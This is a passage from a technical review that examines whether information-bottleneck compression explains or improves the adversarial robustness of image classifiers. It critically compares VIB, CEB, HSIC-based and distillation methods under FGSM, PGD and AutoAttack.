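The distortions don't cleanly separate texture from shape, as Zhang and colleagues admit. Small patches break up texture as well as shape, and extreme pixel values can wipe out shapes. The pixel distortion also shrinks some adversarial perturbations and enlarges others. It nearly erases the difference between pixel values of 0.60 and 0.63, since both end up above 0.998, but it sends 0.49 and 0.52 to opposite ends of the scale. That may partly explain why the ordinary networks responded so irregularly.

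### Fitting random labels

In *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019) reported the opposite, that adversarial training made representations "much less compressed", but they didn't estimate I(X;T).

They took a trained network, froze its weights and gave 10,000 examples random labels of 0 or 1. They then trained a small two-layer network to predict these labels from the frozen representation. Since the labels are random, the small network can only memorise them, which requires telling the individual examples apart. This should be difficult if the representation has merged many examples, so a high score indicates weak compression. Guessing would score about 50%.

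They also tested networks trained with Manifold Mixup, which blends the activations of two examples at a randomly chosen layer and trains the network to predict their labels in the same proportions. Their own method, interpolated adversarial training, does this with both unaltered and adversarial examples.

| Training | Adversarial examples used | Random labels fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 92.08% |
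| Adversarial (PGD) | Yes | 97.00% |
| Manifold Mixup | No | 64.17% |
| Interpolated adversarial, with Manifold Mixup | Yes | 71.00% |

Adding adversarial examples raised the score by 5 points without mixing and by 7 points with it. Mixing lowered the score by more than 25 points. The score is evidently a poor indicator of robustness, since Lamb and colleagues report that interpolated adversarial training (71%) is about as robust as ordinary adversarial training (97%), and the normally trained network scored between the two.

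In a second experiment, Lamb and colleagues trained five-layer networks with a 30-unit layer after the first hidden layer on MNIST. For each class, they computed the singular values of that layer's activations, which describe how far the activations spread in each of several perpendicular directions. PGD training greatly increased the number of large singular values, so activations within a class varied in more directions. Training on FGSM examples had a smaller effect.

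The random-label test and the estimates by Zhang and colleagues measure different things. In a deterministic network, almost every picture has its own activations, so a powerful enough network could fit any labels from either kind of representation. The test therefore measures how easily a small network can fit random labels in limited time, while the kernel estimates measure how far apart the activations are relative to a fixed amount of noise.

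Suppose one network's activations for different pictures vary along a single direction, with a standard deviation 15 times that of the noise. Another network's activations vary along ten independent directions, with a standard deviation half that of the noise in each. If the variation is Gaussian, the noisy activations carry 3.9 bits about the picture in the first network and 1.6 bits in the second. But random labels should be easier to fit in the second. Along a single line, 10,000 random labels switch between 0 and 1 about 5,000 times, and a small network would have to learn nearly every switch. With ten directions, there are many more ways to draw a boundary between the two labels. The noise doesn't affect the fit because it is added only to estimate the information.

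Adversarial training could therefore lower the kernel estimate and raise the random-label score in the same network. The singular values are harder to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' results, because activations that spread widely in more directions should raise a kernel estimate too. But the two groups used different networks and layers, and Lamb and colleagues looked only at the spread within classes. Zhu and colleagues, who used a trainable estimator, also found more information about the input in adversarially trained networks.

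Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2020), in *Adversarial Concurrent Training*, repeated the random-label test with a different training method and found the reverse. Their method trains two networks side by side, one on adversarial examples and one on unaltered pictures, and penalises each when its output differs from the other's. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, both networks were harder to fit to random labels than an ordinarily trained one.

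Both networks tested as more compressed than an ordinary one, but only the one trained on adversarial examples was robust. It classified 53.6% of pictures correctly under 1,000-step PGD with ε = 0.031, compared with 47.5% for standard adversarial training. With the same setting for the disagreement penalty, its partner classified only about 11% correctly under 20-step PGD.

The scale of the activations may also affect this test. Arani and colleagues found that the weights of their robust network were smaller in every layer than those of a network trained by standard adversarial training. If the robust network's activations were also smaller, a small network trained on them for a fixed time would learn more slowly, and the activations would appear to contain less information than they do.

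### Entropic retraining

Sperl and Böttinger (2020), in *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks*, looked for an effect of adversarial training on a network's activations and then tried to produce the same effect directly, without adversarial examples. If low information made networks robust, this approach should produce robust networks.

Their measure resembles entropy. For a layer with activations h₁, h₂ and so on, they computed

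E = −Σ hⱼ log hⱼ

They divided E by the number of units in each layer and averaged over layers to get one number for the network, E_N. A second number, E_T, is the average drop in the undivided E from one layer to the next. The middle layers cancel out of this average, so E_T depends only on E in the first and last layers and on the number of layers. During adversarial training of LeNet-5 on MNIST, E_N fell and E_T rose.

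Entropic retraining further trains an already trained network on ordinary images, with a penalty added to the loss that pulls E_T towards a target above its original value. The target is 65% higher for the MNIST networks and 1% higher for the CIFAR-10 network. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded before and after retraining, with perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. BIM is an attack similar to PGD, but it usually starts from the original image instead of a random point nearby.

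| Network | PGD | BIM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 99.92% → 14.48% | 99.95% → 3.48% | 79.56% → 2.95% |
| Larger network, MNIST | 99.76% → 1.07% | 99.65% → 0.06% | 59.89% → 0.06% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 100% → 83.15% | 100% → 80.05% | 96.17% → 75.75% |

These figures, even the impressive ones for MNIST, don't support the bottleneck explanation, because E isn't an entropy. It applies the entropy formula to activations, which aren't probabilities. Activations of 1 and 2 give E = −1.39 with natural logarithms, and doubling them gives −6.93, but the entropy of a set of outcomes can't be negative. E falls as activations grow beyond about 0.37, whereas a binned estimate of I(X;T) tends to rise as they grow. The fall in E_N during adversarial training might therefore mean only that the activations got larger. E_N has little in common with the information that Terzi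 and colleagues found adversarial training reduces, although Sperl and Böttinger thought the two results matched.

The robustness itself is also doubtful. The larger MNIST network classifies 99.07% of unaltered digits correctly, so an attack success rate of 1.07% implies a robust accuracy of about 98%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 93.2% under 40-step PGD at the same ε, and 89.3% under a stronger version. A method that never uses an attack in training is unlikely to do so much better, and gradient masking would explain the result more simply.

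The gap between PGD and BIM on LeNet-5 supports the same conclusion. Before retraining, both attacks succeeded almost every time. Afterwards, PGD succeeded four times as often as BIM, as one would expect if the gradients had become unhelpful near the original digits but remained usable a short distance away.

Sperl and Böttinger also tried an attack by Carlini and Wagner, but on MNIST it mostly returned black images. After they discarded these, the attack fooled even the unprotected LeNet-5 only 4.16% of the time, so its failure after retraining is little evidence that retraining helped. They left attacks designed against their method to future work.

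On CIFAR-10, PGD still succeeded 83.15% of the time, and robust accuracy was about 14%, well below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for adversarial training at a similar perturbation limit.

### A bottleneck based on synergy

Another response to the conflicting measurements is to change the quantity on the horizontal axis, as Westphal and colleagues did with their synergy-based complexity term. For N input features, such as pixels, the term is

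(1/2N) · Σᵢ [ I(Xᵢ;Q) + I(X₋ᵢ;Q) ]

Xᵢ is a single feature and X₋ᵢ is all the others. Q combines the network's output with the true label, and gives more weight to pairs that occur more often than they would by chance. When the network is always right, Q is effectively the label.

Three tasks with two binary inputs and a perfect network show how the term behaves:

| Task | Complexity term | I(X;T) if T holds only the label |
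|---|---|---|
| The label is 1 when two fair coin flips differ | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The label copies one flip, and the other is irrelevant | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| The two inputs are always equal, and the label copies them | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The term is lowest when no single input gives any information about the output and highest when each input is enough to determine the output by itself. It is calculated from inputs and outputs without the hidden layers, so each network has one path on the new plane instead of one per layer. It therefore can't be used to defend premise 1, which is about the information that hidden layers discard.

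Using binned estimates, Westphal and colleagues found that the new term fell during training in networks with tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus and swish activations, while I(X;T) fell only with tanh. The new term also fell in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, after they reduced each image to 50 numbers to make the calculation manageable.

Other estimators gave less consistent results. With kernel density estimation, the new term still fell for all five activation functions, but I(X;T) fell for none of them, not even tanh. With an estimator that first makes each variable Gaussian, both terms often fell, and the new term frequently rose again later. Neither estimator produced an interpretable path for the ResNets. So this kind of compression also depends on how it is measured, though less than the original kind does.

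The complexity term has another weakness with images. Removing one pixel from an image of a digit leaves 783, which are nearly always enough to identify the image within the dataset, and so to determine the network's output and the label. I(X₋ᵢ;Q) then equals the entropy of Q, whichever pixel is removed. Half of the term therefore measures little more than how varied the outputs are. Its value is lower when the outputs cluster around ten patterns, one for each digit, than when they are scattered over many.

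This matters for the earlier FGSM test, in which the term stayed high at ε = 1.0, which seemed to indicate adversarial vulnerability. Westphal and colleagues trained a tanh network with four hidden layers for 10,000 epochs. They averaged the losses on unaltered digits and on FGSM examples, with ε set to 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0. The term fell quickly in the networks that learned properly.

At ε = 1.0, every pixel with a nonzero gradient becomes fully black or fully white, whatever its original value. Half of the loss therefore measures how well the network classifies digits from a map of its own gradient signs, and a network that hasn't learned the task will tend to have scattered outputs.

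A measure of vulnerability should also distinguish the other two networks. The one trained at ε = 0.01 was trained only against tiny changes, so an attack at ε = 0.1 should fool it more often than it fools the network trained at ε = 0.1. Westphal and colleagues instead emphasise the contrast between networks that learned and one that largely failed to. To show that the term tracks vulnerability, they would need to attack all three networks with the same ε and compare each network's robust accuracy with its value of the term, preferably using networks with similar accuracy on unaltered digits.

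Their theory is of little help here. They prove that the usual bottleneck objective, written as a quantity to maximize, can't exceed the new one. But the proof assumes that the network fits its training data perfectly, which is least plausible for the network trained at ε = 1.0.

### How far attacks move a representation

Ismalej and colleagues measured how far an attack moves an image's activations instead of using mutual information. This measure is closer to the claim about robustness in premise 3, since a representation that resists attacks should barely change.

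They trained 48 networks on 1,000 MNIST digits. Each had two hidden ReLU layers, of 128 and 64 units. Three networks had ordinary training and the other 45 trained on one of three single-step attacks, at five strengths and from three random starts each. All three attacks use the gradient but scale it differently:

- FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down.
- The ℓ2 attack scales the gradient so that the whole perturbation has length ε.
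- The attack they call ℓ∞ divides the gradient by its largest entry, so usually only one pixel moves by the full ε and the rest move less.

They compared the last hidden layer's activations for unaltered and attacked digits. They measured displacement, which is the average distance an attack moves a digit divided by the typical distance between two unaltered digits. They also measured how often an attacked digit's original was still among its ten nearest unaltered digits, and tested whether the two sets of activations had the same overall distribution.

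When each network faced the attack it had trained on, the ℓ∞ networks lost the least accuracy, but they were the worst of the three by the geometric measures. At the highest strength, attacks moved their digits by an average of 0.233 of the typical distance, and only 30% stayed near their originals. The FGSM networks were the most stable by these measures. Ismalej and colleagues concluded that accuracy and geometry can rank the same defences in opposite ways.

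Most of this conflict comes from the attacks. At the highest strength, where ε is 32/255 for FGSM and the ℓ∞ attack and 2.0 for the ℓ2 attack, they compare as follows:

| Training | Average ℓ2 length of its own attack | Accuracy lost to its own attack | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | — | — | 3.8% |
| FGSM | 2.63 | 32.6 points | 53.3% |
| ℓ2 | 1.50 | 39.8 points | 48.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.64 | 17.3 points | 19.2% |

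The ℓ∞ attack's perturbation is only a quarter as long as FGSM's, although both attacks have the same limit on each pixel. The ℓ∞ networks did best because they were tested against the easiest attack. Under FGSM, the ranking by accuracy matches the ranking by geometry, with the FGSM networks first and the ℓ∞ networks last among the defended ones. The ℓ∞ networks also come last under the other two attacks at this strength, but there the ℓ2 networks outperform the FGSM networks. Ismalej and colleagues recognise that the attacks are unequal and suggest that later work match them by actual perturbation size.

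This does not explain the whole difference. Under FGSM at the highest strength, displacement was 0.414 in the ordinary networks, 0.300 in the ℓ∞ networks and 0.206 in the FGSM networks. Compared with FGSM training, training on the ℓ∞ attack therefore gave about half the gain in stability but only about a quarter of the reduction in lost accuracy. Accuracy changes only when a digit crosses a decision boundary, so a representation can become noticeably more stable before many more digits are classified correctly under attack.

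No adversarially trained network had a larger displacement than the normally trained ones under any attack at any strength. This supports the idea that robust representations move less. It does not show whether they hold less information, because a network can keep every detail of a digit and still respond only slightly to small changes in it.

The experiment uses tiny networks on MNIST, an easy task, and its main geometric results come from a three-dimensional map of the activations, which can distort distances. A more serious limitation is that all the attacks take a single step. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at large ε can have no resistance to PGD, so the FGSM networks that rank first here in both accuracy and stability might do badly under a stronger attack.

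## Training with an information bottleneck as a defence

If carrying less information about the input makes a network robust, adding a compression penalty to its training should make it harder to fool. Researchers can test this prediction directly by training networks with and without the penalty and attacking both. In early tests, the penalty seemed to help a great deal, but stronger attacks removed most of the gain.

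### The variational bottleneck loss

The bottleneck objective, −I(T;Y) + βI(X;T), can't be used directly as a training loss because both terms depend on probability distributions that are too complex to compute for a large network and real photographs. Alemi and colleagues replaced each term with a bound that can be computed.

The first part of the network, the encoder, produces a noisy representation. For each image x, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every unit of the code T, which is then drawn at random from the Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation. The MNIST networks had 256 such units. The noise makes I(X;T) finite, so the penalty can reduce it.

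The label term requires p(y|t), the true probability of each label given the code. Alemi and colleagues replaced it with the output of a trained classifier, q(y|t). A classifier's average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that really remains about the label, so

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y|t)

Suppose two labels are equally common and a code makes one of them 90% likely. The code carries 0.53 bits of information about the label. If the classifier gives that label a probability of only 70%, the lower bound on that information is 0.36 bits. Training the classifier tightens the bound, and because the label entropy H(Y) is constant, raising the bound is the same as lowering the cross-entropy loss.

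The input term is the average divergence between one picture's cloud of codes and the distribution of codes over all pictures:

I(X;T) = average of D[ p(t|x) ‖ p(t) ]

Computing p(t) would require combining the clouds of every possible picture. Alemi and colleagues put a fixed distribution r(t) in its place, a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every unit. The substitution adds D[p(t) ‖ r(t)] to the average, which is never negative, so the result is an upper bound on I(X;T). For a Gaussian code, each unit contributes

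½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats

A unit with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has no penalty. Reducing σ to 0.1, which makes the code more precise, raises the penalty to 1.8 nats. Moving μ to 3 while keeping σ at 1 raises it to 4.5 nats.

Together, the two bounds give the VIB loss:

average of [ −log q(y|t) + β · D[ p(t|x) ‖ r(t) ] ]

Training by gradient descent requires a gradient that passes through the random draw. This is possible if t is computed as μ + σn, where n is a number drawn from a standard Gaussian. The randomness is then outside the network, so the gradient with respect to μ and σ is easy to calculate. One draw per picture is enough in training, but Alemi and colleagues averaged the classifier's output over 12 draws in their attack tests.

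The penalty can overstate the information in the code. If every picture had the same cloud, with μ = 3 and σ = 1, the code would contain no information about the picture, but the penalty would still be 4.5 nats per unit. Training can therefore reduce the penalty partly by moving all the codes towards zero.

### Attacks on VIB networks

The best VIB network had an error rate of 1.13% on unaltered MNIST digits, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network of the same design. Alemi and colleagues then attacked 1,000 test digits with FGSM. At ε = 0.35, ordinary networks classified about 5% of the digits correctly, and networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, classified about 16% correctly. VIB networks were more accurate than both, and their advantage grew with β.

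They also used an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest perturbation, measured by ℓ2 norm, that changes the network's answer. It fooled the ordinary and dropout networks every time. VIB networks kept significantly higher accuracy over a broad range of β.

On ImageNet, a VIB classifier trained on features from an already trained network reached 80.12% accuracy while keeping only about 45 bits of information about each picture. Without the penalty on information, it kept over 10,000 bits and reached 78.87%. An attack meant to get 30 pictures labelled "soccer ball" always succeeded against an ordinary classifier. It succeeded only 17 times against VIB, and the average perturbation was 6.7 times as long.

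This success is only partial. The attack changed the VIB network's answer in all 30 cases, and in 13 of them the new answer was a different wrong class. The longer perturbations are also ambiguous evidence of robustness, because an attack returns the shortest perturbation it can find, which may be much longer than the shortest one that exists if the gradients are misleading.

Compression does not easily explain why the VIB networks resisted the Carlini and Wagner attack surprisingly well even as β approached 0, where the loss no longer penalises information. Alemi and colleagues suggested that the noisy code makes the classifier approximately quadratic, and that quadratic classifiers can be more robust than linear ones. But they observed that σ shrinks towards zero as β does. In their approximation, the term that the noise adds is proportional to the noise variance, so it should nearly disappear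 when β is near 0.

### The conditional entropy bottleneck

Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) replaces the single reference distribution r(t) with a separate one for each class, q(t|y). The penalty then bounds I(X;T|Y), the information about the picture that remains in the code once the label is known. A code that identifies only the class can therefore avoid the penalty altogether, whereas VIB penalizes even that information. Fischer reported that switching to CEB could substantially improve adversarial robustness.

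Fischer and Alemi tested the method on a larger scale. In their version, the noise always has a standard deviation of 1 and the loss is

average of [ −log q(y|t) + e^(−ρ) · D[ p(t|x) ‖ q(t|y) ] ]

A lower ρ means stronger compression. In the ideal objective, ρ corresponds to a β of 1/(1 + e^ρ), so ρ = 5 gives a β of about 0.007, ρ = 2 gives 0.12 and ρ = 0 gives 0.5.

They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at 25 values of ρ and attacked them with 20-step PGD. Only the networks with ρ of at least 1 learned the task, and robustness generally increased as ρ decreased. Many of the CEB networks beat the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, even under the ℓ∞ attack that network had trained against. These CEB networks also had 93.9% to 95.1% accuracy on unaltered pictures, compared with 87.3% for the adversarially trained network. If these figures were right, compression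 would provide more robustness than adversarial training with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Fischer and Alemi's results call for caution. Under their ℓ2 attack, an undefended network scored 66%, while the adversarially trained one scored 45.7%. They concluded that adversarial training fails to carry over to attacks not used in training. Another possibility is that PGD was failing to find adversarial examples for the undefended network.

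The attack's step size was also small, at (4/3)ε divided by the number of steps. Twenty such steps can move a pixel by at most 1.33ε, which leaves little room to correct a step in the wrong direction.

The results also depended on batch normalisation, which Fischer and Alemi had removed from these networks. CEB networks that included it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack. Removing it from an ordinary network raised accuracy from 0% to 8%, so part of the measured robustness did not come from the bottleneck.

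The ImageNet experiments used projected gradient descent (PGD) to push images towards randomly chosen wrong classes. Training with the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) raised ResNet152's accuracy under this attack from under 1% to about 17%. Most of the smaller ResNet50 networks stayed below 1% with or without CEB. Attacks that must produce a particular wrong class are easier to resist than attacks that succeed with any wrong class.

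### The re-evaluation

Korshunova and colleagues tested whether gradient masking had inflated these results. Their co-author Alemi had worked on both VIB and CEB.

They first repeated the VIB experiment on MNIST, training ten networks at each β. VIB again did much better under FGSM. But at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can make every image the same solid grey, the networks still scored well above the 10% expected from guessing. FGSM was therefore failing to find adversarial examples that existed.

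They then ran 40-step PGD with ε = 0.2 on the networks with β = 0.01, which had done best under FGSM. As they increased the number of restarts, robust accuracy fell to zero. At ε = 0.1, enough restarts made the VIB networks look less robust than ordinary ones.

Restarts matter so much because one PGD run can fail by chance. If each run has a 10% chance of fooling the network on a given picture, 50 runs have a 99.5% chance of fooling it at least once. Restarts made much less difference to the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues.

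Korshunova and colleagues trained CEB, VIB and ordinary networks based on ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Under 20-step PGD with a single start, some of the ordinary networks had higher accuracy than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. The ordinary networks had no defence, so the attack was unreliable. More restarts again reduced accuracy significantly.

For a better estimate, they combined three stronger attacks. Two were the PGD variants from AutoAttack, each with 100 steps and five restarts. The third, MultiTargeted, targets each wrong class in turn and used 200 steps and ten restarts. Every ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero. The CEB networks' accuracy varied with their random starting weights, and the best network, with ρ = 2, scored 15.8%.

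That score is well below the 45.8% for adversarial training, and it may still overstate the defence's robustness, because all three attacks use gradients. But it isn't negligible, given that *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without adversarial robustness to below 10%.

Korshunova and colleagues called their experiments inconclusive on whether bottleneck networks are more robust than undefended ones. Some CEB networks did significantly better than undefended ones under the strongest attack, but the researchers couldn't explain why others with the same settings did not. They also used a different network from Fischer and Alemi's and simpler changes to the training images, so they didn't retest the original CEB networks.

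### Flat loss around ordinary pictures

Korshunova and colleagues plotted how the loss of the 15.8% CEB network changes as a picture moves away from its original. The loss surface had large flat areas, where a gradient-based attack has little gradient to follow, whereas adversarially trained networks typically have a smooth, sloping surface.

Compression may itself produce this flatness. If the network brings the codes of a class together by making the code almost constant around ordinary pictures, the loss hardly changes there, so its gradient is close to zero. But a decision boundary can still lie within ε of a picture, as with the saturated tanh neuron.

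The same process could explain both sets of results. Stronger compression makes the surface flatter, so weak attacks fail more often and measured robustness rises as β increases or ρ decreases. But an attack with enough restarts eventually finds the boundary. Korshunova and colleagues suggested that the CEB networks might still resist much smaller perturbations.

Testing that would require attacks at several values of ε. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested a different defence this way, using AutoAttack at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

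### Two toy problems

Gradient masking makes results on photographs hard to interpret, so Korshunova and colleagues also studied two problems where the useful features are known.

In the first, the label is 1 or −1 and there are two features. The first feature is spread evenly between 0 and 10 for one class and between −10 and 0 for the other, so its sign always gives the label. The second lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the sign of the first feature, which takes 1 bit. That representation would also be robust, since shifting the second feature by 1, enough to reverse its sign, would not affect it.

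The trained VIB classifier also used the second feature, so shifting that feature reduced its accuracy. For example, a linear classifier that gives the second feature five times the weight of the first is right 97.5% of the time on ordinary inputs, but only 70% of the time when an attacker moves the second feature by 1 against the label. Korshunova and colleagues didn't establish why training had missed the ideal solution, but they suggested the optimisation method, the approximate loss or the conflict between the loss's two terms as possible causes.

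The second problem, taken from Tsipras and colleagues, has one robust feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time and 100 weak features. Each weak feature is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other. An attacker with ε = 0.6 can reverse the sign of every weak feature's mean. VIB was more robust than an ordinary linear classifier when the code's noise stayed on during testing, but not when the classifier received the code's mean instead.

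Compression would probably favour the fragile sum of the 100 weak features over the robust feature, contrary to what Korshunova and colleagues expected. The sum has the right sign 99.87% of the time, so its sign carries 0.985 bits about the label, while the robust feature carries 0.714. Each takes 1 bit to encode, so a bottleneck that kept only one would keep the sign of the sum at every β. The robustness the researchers observed therefore probably came from the noise or from incomplete training, which lasted only 200 steps.

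### Minimising an estimate of information

Later methods replaced the VIB penalty in various ways. *Adversarial Information Bottleneck* attributes the weak adversarial robustness of earlier bottleneck methods to noise, so its method uses none. A second network estimates I(X;T) in the same way as MINE, and the main network trains to lower that estimate while still predicting the label. "Adversarial" refers to this contest between the two networks, and training includes no adversarial examples.

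The true I(X;T) in such a network is infinite or fixed, so the method can reduce only the estimated value. To save computation, the method applies the estimator only to the pixels with the largest gradients, which are the ones the representation responds to most strongly. Discouraging dependence on these pixels may directly lower the network's sensitivity, whether or not the information decreases.

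The tests compared the method with VIB, dropout and Kolchinsky's nonlinear bottleneck (NIB), which adds fixed noise to the code and penalises a bound similar to the kernel estimate described earlier. They used FGSM and also DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the decision boundary as straight and steps towards it. A longer DeepFool perturbation suggests a more robust network.

| Training | MNIST, FGSM ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, FGSM ε = 0.05 | MNIST, DeepFool ℓ2 length | CIFAR-10, DeepFool ℓ2 length |
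|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 25.1% | 1.13 | 0.50 |
| Dropout | 36.1% | 46.5% | 1.86 | 1.02 |
| VIB | 16.4% | 38.7% | 1.36 | 1.11 |
| NIB | 45.1% | 36.6% | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| Adversarial information bottleneck | 72.1% | 41.8% | 2.20 | 1.40 |

The new method did best in three of the four columns. Dropout compressed less for the same amount of label information, but it beat the new method under FGSM on CIFAR-10 and beat VIB in three columns. So the methods that compressed more were not always more robust.

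*Adversarial Information Bottleneck* also proposes choosing β at the knee point of the curve relating I(X;T) and I(T;Y). As β decreases from a large value, the two rise together up to the knee point, after which I(T;Y) levels off while I(X;T) continues to rise. The networks trained with the β at the knee point had the highest accuracy under attack.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable because compressing beyond the knee removes label information. This lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, and robust accuracy can't be higher than that. The rise in accuracy under attack as β increases towards the knee is more informative, but the evidence for it comes from FGSM attacks on MNIST, where Korshunova and colleagues found that a similar rise for VIB disappeared under PGD with restarts. The tests of the new method didn't include PGD.

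### Penalties on dependence

Another group of methods replaces mutual information with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Roughly, HSIC compares many pairs of images and measures whether images with similar pixels also have similar activations. It is easy to calculate from a batch and, unlike mutual information, depends on the distances between images and between their activations. But each pair consists of two different images, which are usually much further apart than an image and its perturbed copy.

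HBaR, by Wang and colleagues, adds an HSIC penalty to ordinary training at every hidden layer. The penalty discourages the layer's dependence on the input and encourages its dependence on the label. *IB-RAR* applies the same idea only to the layers where it appears to help most. It also deletes the 5% of channels in the last convolutional layer that depend least on the label.

Without adversarial training, IB-RAR gave a VGG16 network 35.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255. Adding the parts one at a time shows where the improvement comes from:

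| Training of VGG16 | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.99% | 11.80% | 0.10% |
| With the compression term only | 41.69% | 9.98% | 0.16% |
| With the label term only | 91.50% | 31.66% | 0.06% |
| With both terms | 92.03% | 43.49% | 12.39% |
| With both terms and channels deleted | 91.50% | 55.92% | 35.86% |

The compression term alone ruined accuracy on clean inputs and gave no protection against attacks, so it can help only in combination with the label term. The label term alone nearly tripled accuracy under FGSM but did not improve it under PGD. Removing a few channels then accounted for most of the final accuracy under attack. In a ResNet18, the full method reached only 5.37% accuracy under PGD.

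An accuracy of 35.86% under ten-step PGD isn't strong evidence of robustness, because Korshunova and colleagues had seen undefended networks score over 45.8% under 20 steps. *IB-RAR* also describes a PGD attack on the method's full loss, including the HSIC terms, which lowered accuracy further, although the network still did better than an ordinary one. The paper acknowledges that bottleneck methods can't match strong adversarial training on their own.

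Adding IB-RAR to adversarial training raised VGG16's accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 42.45% to 45.09%. For ResNet18, the gain was only 0.34 points with standard adversarial training and 2.75 points, to 48.92%, with a variant called MART. The Carlini and Wagner attack hardly worked on the ResNet18 networks. It left one adversarially trained network with 74.09% accuracy, compared with 75.05% on unaltered pictures, so its results are little evidence of robustness.

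### Bottleneck distillation and AutoAttack

Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". In information bottleneck distillation, which Kuang and colleagues proposed in 2023, the teacher is adversarially trained and the student also trains on adversarial examples. The loss that *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* attributes to them has two parts. One part makes the student's predictions match the teacher's. The other, which stands in for the compression term, is

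β · Σ a_ij · (teacher's features at layer i − student's features at layer j)²

The weights a_ij determine which layers to match. The matching term doesn't directly limit information, because a student that copied the teacher's features exactly would reduce the term to zero while keeping all the information those features contain about the image.

The 2026 paper extends the method with a second teacher, trained on unaltered pictures, and compares ten methods under AutoAttack. These are some of its results:

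| Method | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.40% | 47.76% | 25.48% |
| TRADES | 83.51% | 49.75% | 24.94% |
| HBaR | 85.07% | 49.75% | 25.25% |
| RSLAD | 83.40% | 51.49% | 28.39% |
| Bottleneck distillation, one teacher | 83.62% | 51.78% | 29.04% |
| Bottleneck distillation, two teachers | 84.02% | 51.89% | 28.79% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances accuracy and robustness. RSLAD distils a robust teacher's predictions without a bottleneck. It is unclear from the comparison whether HBaR was trained with adversarial examples, but its score equals that of TRADES, which suggests that it was.

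The bottleneck methods do well here, but each should be compared with the closest method without a bottleneck. HBaR was 2 points better than standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on CIFAR-100. Bottleneck distillation beat RSLAD by 0.29 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.65 on CIFAR-100. An accuracy near 50% on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the 0.29-point difference could easily be chance. Increasing the student from 11 to 21 million weights made a larger difference, raising bottleneck distillation's accuracy from 51.78% to 53.52%.

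Differences in training can also affect robustness more than a bottleneck does. In this comparison, a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training scored 51.47% under PGD, higher than any ResNet18 result in *IB-RAR*, with or without its penalty. The two papers may have run the attack differently, though.

### Compression, noise and masked gradients

The improvements reported for these methods could come from compression, from the noise that many of them add, or from gradients that mislead the attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises an established checklist for ruling out the last explanation, which is to design attacks for the particular defence, use several kinds of attack and verify that the attacks have converged. The early tests of VIB and CEB and the tests of the adversarial information bottleneck didn't meet this standard.

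Restarts and stronger attacks are the most direct test for masked gradients. They removed all of VIB's apparent robustness on MNIST at ε = 0.2, and much of CEB's on CIFAR-10. Masking is unlikely to explain the AutoAttack results in the 2026 comparison, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* makes the same point about its own results. But most or all of the methods in the 2026 comparison also use adversarial training, so their scores don't show that compression alone can protect a network.

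The effect of noise is harder to separate from that of compression, because removing the compression penalty tends to weaken the effect of the noise too. In CEB, the noise has a fixed size, so a network without the penalty could multiply its codes by 100 and make the noise irrelevant. In VIB, the network learns to reduce the noise's standard deviation, σ, when the penalty's weight, β, is small.

Switching off the noise at test time gives a partial answer. This made no noticeable difference to Alemi and colleagues' results, but it did change Korshunova and colleagues' results, both on MNIST and in the second toy problem. Fischer and Alemi always tested CEB without noise, so random outputs can't explain their results. Noise during training still could. Dropout, which adds noise without a compression penalty, provides some evidence for this, as it often did better than VIB in the tests of the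 adversarial information bottleneck. However, Alemi and colleagues found the opposite, and both groups used attacks that masked gradients can defeat. If noise stays on during testing, the attack also has to average over it, as in Popovic and colleagues' tests.

The best remaining evidence that compression improves robustness comes from the CEB networks that kept some accuracy under Korshunova and colleagues' strongest attacks. But the robustness of networks with the same ρ and different starting weights varied widely, so the strength of the penalty doesn't determine robustness by itself. These networks may have ended up with different amounts of compression, and comparing each one's final I(X;T) with its robust accuracy would show whether the more compressed networks were more robust.

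A better-controlled experiment would keep the noise in proportion to the size of the code and vary only the compression penalty, with no adversarial training. It would then test the trained networks at several values of ε, using attacks that average over the noise and attacks that use no gradients. None of the experiments described here does all of this.
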